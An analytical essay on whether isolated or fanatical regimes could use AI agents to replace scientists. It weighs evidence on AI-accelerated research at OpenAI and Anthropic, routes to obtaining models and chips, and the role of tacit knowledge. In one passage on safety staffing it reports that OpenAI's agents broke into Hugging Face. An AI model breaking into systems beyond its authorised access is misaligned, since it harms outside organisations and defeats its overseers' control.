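Heavier use of agents does not necessarily mean faster progress. In October OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher's use cost $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Yet on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch's own version since late 2024. If the two figures were comparable, progress would be only about 17% faster. But this comparison may miss a recent speed-up, because agent use was still low for most of the period.

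Evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. It had access to test scores for unreleased models, training compute records, staff numbers and internal surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

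METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's own version of the Epoch index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on this and other evidence, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

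Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast as before, and METR attributes perhaps 80% of that acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR stresses that this share is uncertain, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If we take both figures literally, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI makes its research about 1.6 times as fast.

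That is far less than staff at Anthropic report. Those using its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff using an older model had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight, because they came from quick, informal polls and because a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by as much. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

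Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the gain in researchers' output from the amount of code they merged. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree. He adds that Claude checked the mathematics but no human besides him did.

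There are reasons to doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, though they leave AI's share open. This need not contradict METR, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without its training compute growing any faster. Naam also notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with the leaders, which is presumably easier than going first. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself warns that the index covers work that is easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

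Outsiders cannot settle this, because before METR published its report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could give others a roadmap for going faster. METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That is some reason to trust METR's judgement, but a foreign government could not learn from the public report how to reproduce what Anthropic did.

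Anthropic's index of automation has risen much faster than the company's rate of progress. In September the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as of August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, an organisation concerned with AI safety. Todd expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation by the end of that year is plausible. His forecast has a weak basis, because it relies on half a year of ratings that Anthropic's models gave to their own work.

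### Faster researchers, fewer researchers or none

The evidence is good enough to say that AI makes researchers at these companies faster, though nobody knows by how much. OpenAI made this judgement formally in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for two models it released in November. It rated the stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "High" for AI self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol fell short of that level. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released to the public.

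In 2025, OpenAI defined the High level as a model that helps each researcher about as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have helped in 2024. The level above, "Critical", was for fully automated AI research. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. This result fits the High rating well, but all 28 researchers were still there to direct the model.

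Speeding up researchers helps a regime much less than replacing them would. In the worked example above, AI labour was added to human labour, so a regime with a tenth of its rival's researchers almost caught up once both sides had plenty of AI labour. An assistant multiplies what each person does. If AI makes every researcher twice as productive, a rival with ten times as many researchers still has ten times as much research labour. With equal compute, this doubling would raise the ratio of the regime's output to its rival's from 0.18 to 0.25 if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, leave it at 0.32 if the elasticity is 1, and lower it from 0.43 to 0.36 if the elasticity is 2.

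Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, not by contributing fully autonomously. If that is typical, automation in late 2026 mostly preserves the advantage of whoever has the better scientists. Assistance and autonomy overlap, because an agent that finishes a four-hour task alone has done half a day of a person's work. But agents do this unevenly, and mostly on work that somebody else has defined.

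Neither company's figures show that a laboratory could manage without most of its researchers. Agents that fail at three-quarters of inference coding and two-thirds of training launches would need people to finish the job. OpenAI even had to increase human effort on safety and alignment (making models do what their developers intend) by 77% between January and September, through hiring and transfers. The growth sped up after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. A regime could decide not to do this work, but its agents might then do something similar on its own networks.

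A regime that only wanted to copy the leading AI laboratories might be able to replace a larger share of its staff than these figures suggest. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Reproducing a published method is a fairly well-defined task, because someone has already shown that it works and roughly what the result should look like. The companies' success rates come from laboratories trying to do something new, where agents are probably at more of a disadvantage.

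No evidence suggests that a laboratory could manage without any researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. It saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more, and no clear evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in that conclusion. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says that this system would still work under human supervision.

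All of these measurements come from companies in open societies with some of the best AI researchers in the world. Those researchers chose which tasks to delegate, wrote the instructions, and stepped in when the agents got stuck, so the 46% success rate partly reflects their skill. Less skilled staff might give worse instructions and miss more mistakes. They might also gain more from the agents, because they can do less themselves. We can't tell from OpenAI's figures or METR's study which effect would be larger.

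The companies also had tools that others lack. The acceleration METR measured depends partly on models Anthropic had not released. Without them, the estimate would be closer to the 1.7 that Anthropic published with an earlier model, Haiku 5.5. Money is a smaller obstacle, at least for a state. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's agents would cost about $600,000 over 250 working days, so agents for a hundred researchers who used them as heavily would cost about $60 million a year. Even a poor government could afford that for a programme it cared about, if someone would sell it the service.

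## How a closed regime would obtain models and chips

The leading American AI companies do not offer their services in Iran or North Korea. A regime there that wanted agents like OpenAI's would have to rent them under false names, copy a model by training on its answers, steal one, or download one that its developer has published.

### Renting, copying and stealing

A regime that rented a model would get the best one on the market, with each upgrade as it went on sale, and would run it on somebody else's chips. People working for closed regimes already do this on a small scale. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean operatives had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies. A research programme would be harder to hide than a few job applicants, since its bills could run to tens of millions of dollars a year, and the regime could lose all access on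 the day the company noticed. It would also never get the models that companies keep for their own use, which partly account for the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic.

Copying a model by training on its answers is called distillation. The regime would send a strong model a great many questions and train its own weaker model to answer the same way. Nobody could take the resulting model away, but making it requires a decent model to start from, chips to train it, and access to the stronger model for as long as the copying lasts. In early 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models.

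It is uncertain how much of a model's ability distillation transfers. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In these preliminary tests, it did better on cyberattack tasks than GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, but much worse than the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. One plausible reason is that closed models often refuse to help with attacks, which leaves few good answers to copy. A regime that relied on distillation would also need access to a newer model each time it wanted to catch up.

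Theft would give the regime a frontier model, perhaps one that its developer had not released. There seems to be no well-documented public case of a state stealing a leading model's weights (its trained parameters), but a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet. North Korea has capable hackers. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, but that theft is only weak evidence that the same people could get past an AI company's defences.

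To get a better model than the one it stole, a regime would have to improve the stolen model at home or steal again from a company that had probably tightened its security. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* recommends better information security at AI companies and controls on compute to keep the most powerful systems away from fanatics.

### How far behind a downloaded model is

Downloading an open-weight model is much easier than any of this, and the developer cannot undo it. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems that nobody monitors. But the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones in ability.

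Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

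Government testers have found longer lags. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the frontier, but CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, put it about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as a closed model released six months earlier.

The average hides large differences between kinds of work. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 99% and the closed model GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test that required models to rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The mathematics problems are too easy to reveal much of a gap between the two models, and rewriting programs is much closer to the daily work of AI research. An index that relies heavily on familiar public tests may therefore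 overstate open-weight models' ability to do AI research.

AISI's finding is narrower, because it tested only cyber skills and warned against drawing conclusions about anything else. It found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, but if open-weight models really are worse at sustained work, that would matter for research. In October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The tests differ, so this doesn't show that the gap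 has widened again.

Depending on the test, a regime that downloads the best available model gets one that matches closed models released roughly three to eight months earlier. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores in private before those releases, in which case the true gap is longer.

A regime that relies on a downloaded model falls another day behind every day until someone publishes a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and by 3 December it was 93 days behind. The regime no longer needs its own AI researchers to get improvements, but it depends on researchers abroad to keep making them and on their employers to keep publishing them for free.

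For a fanatical regime this is still a considerable gain, because it does not have to tolerate or listen to those researchers. But it cannot control what they publish. Epoch AI lists one Alibaba model from July 2025 as open-weight, but several of the company's later models are available only as a paid service. Companies in both China and the United States release open-weight models, so the supply would probably survive if one company stopped publishing, but it is not guaranteed to last.

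A downloaded model also doesn't come with everything needed to make the next one. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of the training data. A regime can adapt such a model to its own purposes, but it would have to work out for itself how to train a better one.

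### Who has the chips

Even running a downloaded model can be difficult. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. Smaller models are easier to run but less capable. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

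The world's AI chips are heavily concentrated in a few countries. In a 2025 dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the total performance and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. These shares are rough, because the dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and is now more than a year and a half old. A chip's location also doesn't always show who controls its use, because a company in one country can rent chips in another.

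No public count reliably shows how much of the world's AI compute is held by any of the three states that Althaus and his co-authors call clearly fanatical. Their share is presumably smaller than their 0.5% share of the world's economic output, because sanctions make chips harder for them to buy than most goods.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022, and has repeatedly changed the rules. Its embargoes on Iran and North Korea are much broader. Russia has faced tight controls on electronics since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

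Smugglers get round these rules, but nobody knows how often. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that export controls work much better against large purchases than small ones. A thousand chips would be less than 1% of the median estimate. At around $30,000 each, they would cost about $30 million before the smugglers' markup, and North Korea could pay that from the Bybit theft alone. A frontier data centre would be far harder to assemble in secret, because it takes hundreds of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.

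What the public record shows about particular countries is patchy.

- **Russia** is the best documented, because its companies used to enter their machines in an international ranking of supercomputers. The largest that the technology company Yandex listed in 2021 had about 1,600 Nvidia A100 chips, a model that is now several generations old. It is much less clear what Russia has bought since the 2022 sanctions.
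- **Iran** unveiled a supercomputer called Simorgh in 2021. It was small by the standards of AI, and its stated performance comes from Iranian officials.
- **North Korea** has researchers who publish papers on machine learning, some of them with Chinese colleagues. The papers are evidence of interest and some skill, but they don't reveal how many chips the country has.

There is too little evidence to estimate even roughly how many chips Iran and North Korea have. Either country could have a few thousand smuggled or rented chips that public information doesn't reveal.

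### Why one download is not a research programme

Suppose a poor regime has smuggled in 1,000 chips about as fast as Nvidia's H100 and downloaded Kimi K3 to act as its AI researcher. If it uses a fifth of the chips to run the model, as in the production example above, it has enough for three copies of Mozilla's 64-chip set-up. Each copy can serve many agents at once, so the regime might well have more research labour than it ever had from people.

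The other 800 chips are for experiments and training. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, an earlier model from January 2026. If each of the regime's chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed, a training run of that size would occupy all 800 for 210 days, leaving none for experiments. If only a tenth of their compute went to final training runs, as in the estimate for OpenAI above, the regime would need nearly six years to match the compute used for Kimi K2.5.

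A regime that only copied known methods would need fewer experiments, and followers can also get by on less compute than leaders. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on Epoch's index, using about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, so the ratio could be far off. Even if followers do need that much less compute, the next free model from Moonshot, Kimi's developer, would reach the regime long before its own programme finished. Poor regimes therefore have little reason to automate AI research at home while others publish the results of their own research.

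If the publishing stopped, the lag would probably grow. A regime that was six months behind when its supply ended, and whose own research then moved at half the speed of the frontier, would be 18 months behind after two years. This assumes that its speed relative to the leaders stays constant, but a regime with a weaker model also has a weaker AI researcher, so it would tend to lose more ground as the gap widened. Even if the lag stayed constant in months, the gap in capability could grow. If the frontier gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a four-month lag is a gap of about 5 points, and if the pace doubles, the gap is about 9.

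Mozilla's figures seem to contradict this. Mozilla calculated that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, which would mean that the followers are catching up. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but the trend may be real. However, the developers behind it have many more chips than a fanatical regime could get, and they can learn from the leaders' products as soon as they go on sale. The trend is therefore weak evidence of how a regime would do once it lost access to other people's progress.

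### Three kinds of regime

The argument from automation looks very different depending on which regime would be making use of it.

A poor, isolated regime such as North Korea has the most to gain from AI labour relative to what it has now. South Koreans are more than 20 times as wealthy as North Koreans, and the North has few trained researchers to spare. But the same poverty and isolation limit its access to chips. In the worked example, automation did nothing to close a gap in compute, and North Korea almost certainly has far less than a tenth of the compute of the United States. Automation therefore does not offer North Korea a believable way to reach the frontier of AI on its own.

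A rich state that already had large data centres and then turned fanatical would be in a much better position, because it would start with chips, good models and staff who knew how to use them. No such state exists today under the classification used by Althaus and his co-authors, but they warn that an authoritarian state can become totalitarian comparatively easily. If such a state drove out many of its scientists, as Germany did after 1933, it could use its existing compute to do their work. With as much compute as its rival, it could make up nearly all of the loss, as in the worked example, provided AI could do everything the missing scientists did.

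A closed regime's weak point would be its supply of new chips. If other countries cut off that supply and doubled their own compute every year, a regime that began level with them would have a quarter of their compute after two years. It would have to automate its research before it fell too far behind, or make advanced chips itself, which takes separate skills. For a regime that wants to stay near the frontier, the automation argument is strongest in this case.

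A regime may instead want something that others achieved long ago, such as an established type of missile. If the work needs an AI model of a certain ability, that requirement stays fixed, so a six-month lag delays the regime only once, by six months, even if it later falls further behind. The hardware it needs also gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year. Export controls are unlikely to keep such chips out of a country for long.

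The claim that a regime could do without its own AI researchers is most convincing here, because foreigners have already done the research. The regime does not need AI that can improve AI, and it does not need to catch up with anybody. But it would still need people who can build the weapon. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* lists cyberattacks and biological weapons as near-term dangers, partly because AI contributes to them mostly through software, and lists advanced nuclear arms as a long-term danger. A missile programme needs factories, materials and test sites, which better software can only partly replace. North Korea built nuclear weapons before this AI existed. For an established weapon, AI might reduce the number of specialists the regime needs without enabling anything that was impossible before.

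Cyberattacks only partly fit this case, because defenders improve too. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. An open-weight model half a year behind the frontier can evidently still do serious damage. But defenders with newer models may find and fix a weakness before the regime's older model can exploit it, and AISI describes the lag as time for them to prepare. A missile that worked last year will probably still work, but a regime that wanted to keep breaking into well-defended networks would have to keep getting better models.

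## Know-how that is not written down

A regime with good models and enough chips might still lack what experienced researchers know but have never written down. Michael Polanyi named this tacit knowledge, and in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he started from the fact that we can know more than we can tell. People recognise a friend's face without being able to say which features they used. Most cyclists can't explain how they stay upright, and a written explanation would be little help to someone who had never ridden.

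If research depends on skills like these, the regime cannot get them from stolen documents. It has to find people who already have the skills, or let its own people learn by trial and error.

### A laser that nobody built from a paper

The best-known evidence comes from the sociologist Harry Collins (1974), who traced in *The TEA Set* how the skill of building a small, cheap gas laser spread from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it to seven laboratories in Britain. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet Collins found nobody who had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one.

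Secrecy was part of the trouble. The British universities saw one another as competitors, and some scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always shows that you have done something but never includes enough detail for anyone else to do it.

Other omissions were innocent. Collins describes one in the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. The circuit diagram for a laser was correct, but circuit diagrams don't show the length of wires. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which left the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

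Even the laboratories with working lasers did not fully understand them. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to machine them that precisely could not. Two others built lasers that worked, one with electrodes filed roughly to shape and the other with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

This evidence comes from one device and a dozen laboratories, and people had little reason to keep struggling with a paper when they could telephone instead. Collins also accepts that someone could reinvent the laser without reading anything. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version. But the pattern has appeared elsewhere. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat some Russian measurements on sapphire, and Collins (2001)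 attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. In that case, scientists in an unfree country had know-how that the free countries lacked.

### Whether a weapon can be forgotten

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, extended the argument to nuclear weapons. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, their tacit knowledge would be lost when they died, and anyone who later wanted such weapons would have to do something like inventing them again.

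The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises evidence about know-how that is not written down. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave their work top priority, but they needed four years to copy the design, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it.

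Tacit knowledge probably mattered less than the four years suggest, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated. Britain's copy took longer than the original even though Britain had information about the design and several scientists who had worked on the original bomb. Industrial capacity may explain much of the delay in both countries.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude nuclear device reasonably quickly. So missing know-how is a bigger obstacle to a regime that wants a modern arsenal than to one that would settle for a crude device.

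By the 1990s, American weapons designers had put a great deal of their knowledge into simulation programs, some as long as a million lines. But the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that these programs had not removed the need for human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers at the time. The interviews are some evidence that software cannot replace such people, though those programs only calculated what a design would do, whereas a modern AI system might learn from the designers' own decisions.

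### Training large models

For developers of large language models, the equivalent of a laser that won't work is a training run that goes wrong after weeks on a thousand chips. In 2022 Meta published an unusually frank record of such problems in its paper and logbook on OPT-175B, a model it trained on 992 chips over about two months. Hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. Sometimes the loss, the measure of error that training is supposed to reduce, shot up. The engineers then went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model.

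Google's 2022 report on its PaLM model describes a similar repair. The loss spiked about 20 times, and each time the engineers went back about 100 steps and skipped a few hundred batches of data. This worked even though the data wasn't bad, since the same batches caused no spike when used at another point in training. Like the people who built lasers out of banister rail, Google's engineers could fix the problem without fully understanding it. But Google wrote its fix down, so anyone can use it.

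Developers have since turned some of this know-how into software. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 chips, but staff had to do significant work by hand only three times. OPT-175B needed more than a hundred times as many interventions per chip per day, although the two counts may not cover the same things. OpenAI's agents can now handle most of the monitoring tasks that researchers give them.

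Published reports leave out much of what happens before the final run, such as which ideas failed on small models and why the team chose its mix of data. Some leave out nearly everything. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. Like the articles about the laser, the report contained enough to show that the company had built the model.

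This secrecy has not held back competent followers for long. Chinese developers trail the American leaders by months, although they can't see OpenAI's internal work. They have many engineers who learn by practising on large training runs of their own. A regime with a thousand smuggled chips could give its engineers very little of that practice, so its shortage of compute would also leave it short of know-how.

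### Making advanced chips

Know-how is a much more serious obstacle in chipmaking. Manufacturers print the circuits of the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, has mastered the machines for this. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001 and needed nearly two more decades to get to commercial chips.

China finished its own prototype EUV machine in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Former ASML engineers built it, some of them under false names. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that copying the technology would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. A drive begun in 2019 to recruit semiconductor experts working abroad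 offered signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000.

These sources are anonymous, and other accounts are less favorable. Jacobs, in *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality*, calls the Chinese prototype a nonfunctional patchwork of scavenged parts. That contradicts Reuters, though both accounts agree that it has produced no chips. Jacobs also points out that the know-how is spread across ASML's partners and thousands of suppliers. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, for example, and Reuters' sources blamed the prototype's shortcomings largely on the difficulty of getting optics as good. Hiring ASML's engineers presumably does little to solve that, because few of them would know how to make Zeiss's mirrors.

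Getting hold of a complete machine might not supply this know-how either. In June 2026, the American government told ASML that it believed one of the company's EUV machines could be operating in China, which ASML denied (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). If the accusation is true, Chinese engineers have a working example to study. But Collins heard about a British laboratory that had built what looked to its staff like an exact copy of a successful laser, a far simpler device than an EUV machine. The copy didn't work, and the staff gave up when they couldn't find out why.

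The latest reporting suggests slow progress. In October 2026, the Chinese startup Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source. Langdao claims an output of more than 15 watts, whereas commercial machines need roughly 500, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. Nobody outside the company can check the claim. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* suggests that Langdao may have measured the power at the plasma that emits the light, before any is lost on the way to the chip. Langdao's staff told World Journal (*打破壟斷？中國國產EUV光源樣機現身 但落實應用還早*) that foreign restrictions cut China off from knowledge as well as technology, so its developers have to start from nothing.

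Experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade, while people close to the Shenzhen project told Reuters that working chips by 2030 were realistic. These forecasts are for different milestones, since a prototype can make a few chips long before anyone can run a factory with it.

China has got further with machines that use deep ultraviolet light, an older method. A state-owned company in Shanghai has absorbed teams from existing Chinese firms and begun production, and it plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts ASML's output at 130 a year. So a country can rebuild this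 kind of know-how, but China is doing it with thousands of engineers, a great deal of money and many years. North Korea has far fewer engineers and far less money, though it may have as much time.

### Laboratory biology

Of the three fields, only biology has a randomised trial of whether AI can replace an experienced teacher. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they all attempted the same set of laboratory tasks without human guidance. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time.

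Four participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) with the internet only. With so few completions, the trial could have detected only an enormous difference. For more statistical power, Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI somewhat reducing the chance of success, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

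The detailed results are more favorable to AI. People who had it got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, though they seldom finished. But the models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and their users' opinion of them fell over the weeks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including the AI models. These ratings are only opinions, but they are what one would expect if beginners mostly needed to watch someone do the work.

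The trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date, and no published randomised trial seems to have repeated it with 2026 models. It also differs from a regime's situation in an important way, because a government that wanted to train laboratory staff would give them a teacher. Even a country that had lost its best biologists would normally have someone who could show beginners the routine techniques.

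### Skill that can travel as a file

The history of the laser and the bomb comes from a time when only people could have know-how, which may no longer be true. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie, who define explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store and copy without personal contact, for instance in computer files. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that has not been put into words, and so can't effectively be passed on that way. A trained AI model does not fit this scheme, because nobody can read its skills off its billions of parameters, any more than off a cyclist's brain, but anyone who has the file can copy all of them.

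If Fuchs had been able to give the Soviet team a working copy of a Los Alamos designer along with the drawings in 1945, they could have asked it about every problem they ran into, and it would have recognised mistakes that nobody had thought to warn them about. They would still have needed the plutonium. A copied AI model also doesn't retire or die, which would weaken MacKenzie and Spinardi's case that the world could forget how to build the bomb. Political scientists who want disarmament to last have relied on this kind of forgetting too. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the ways to make disarmament irreversible.

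AI systems also learn from records too large for any apprentice to read, such as millions of programs with their bug reports and corrections. These records get better as agents do more of the research, because a developer can keep every command an agent ran and every error that came back, whereas people rarely write up what failed. Complete records matter most for details that nobody realises are important. In software, the code, data and settings are the experiment, so a complete copy includes the equivalent of the wire's length even if nobody has noticed it.

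Developers could gather similar records of physical work. Reuters reports that in the Shenzhen project, a camera films each of about 100 recent graduates as they take apart and reassemble lithography parts. Such footage could one day help train a robot, although Reuters does not suggest that anyone is collecting it for that purpose.

How much a copied model helps depends on what it has practised. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins added that no laboratory had built the laser with help from a go-between who had not built one. A model that has only read about lasers or lithography is such a go-between. A model trained by writing programs, running them and correcting its mistakes has done the work itself, at least in software. This may be why AI agents are so much more useful to OpenAI's researchers than the 2025 models were to beginners in a biology laboratory.

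The model a regime obtained might also lack the know-how it needed. The most valuable know-how about training frontier models is probably in companies' private records, which a developer can leave out when it trains a model for public release. A stolen internal model might contain more of it. Either way, the model's know-how would date from when it was trained, and a regime running a mixture of smuggled chips would encounter faults that had never occurred in the developer's data centres.

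Collins himself raised a deeper objection in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). According to Taber's review of the book, he thought that an important part of tacit knowledge belongs to a society, not to any one person, and that machines can't take part in it. One example is knowing how to use a language properly, because usage keeps changing and nobody has written all the rules down. Language models have since become fluent by learning from a society's writing, so it is hard to maintain that machines can't take part at all. They still seem to depend on that society, though, since a model cut off from it will gradually fall out of date.

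### Robotic laboratories

Robots could give models any experience of physical work they lack. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results in 2024 and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials, partly because its software did not reliably identify the products from X-ray measurements. The robots had mixed and heated the powders well.

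A more recent project went better. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 that GPT-5 had used Ginkgo's robotic laboratory to test more than 36,000 mixtures for producing proteins, and had cut production costs by 40%. GPT-5 chose its next experiments based on its own results, so it was no longer a go-between in Collins's sense.

But people still prepared the materials and loaded them into the machines, and the task suited robots unusually well because it involved thousands of tiny, similar reactions that instruments could measure automatically. Engineers had also spent years building the laboratory before GPT-5 used it. A robotic laboratory records only what its sensors measure, so its records will show that a wire is too long only if somebody has thought to measure it. With enough attempts, the system might discover the problem anyway, as the first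 laser builders did. Repeated attempts are practical with drops of liquid, but much less so with mirrors that take months to make.

A regime would have to import or build a robotic laboratory, because it can't download one, and employ technicians whose skill in keeping it running is also largely tacit.

### Software and physical production

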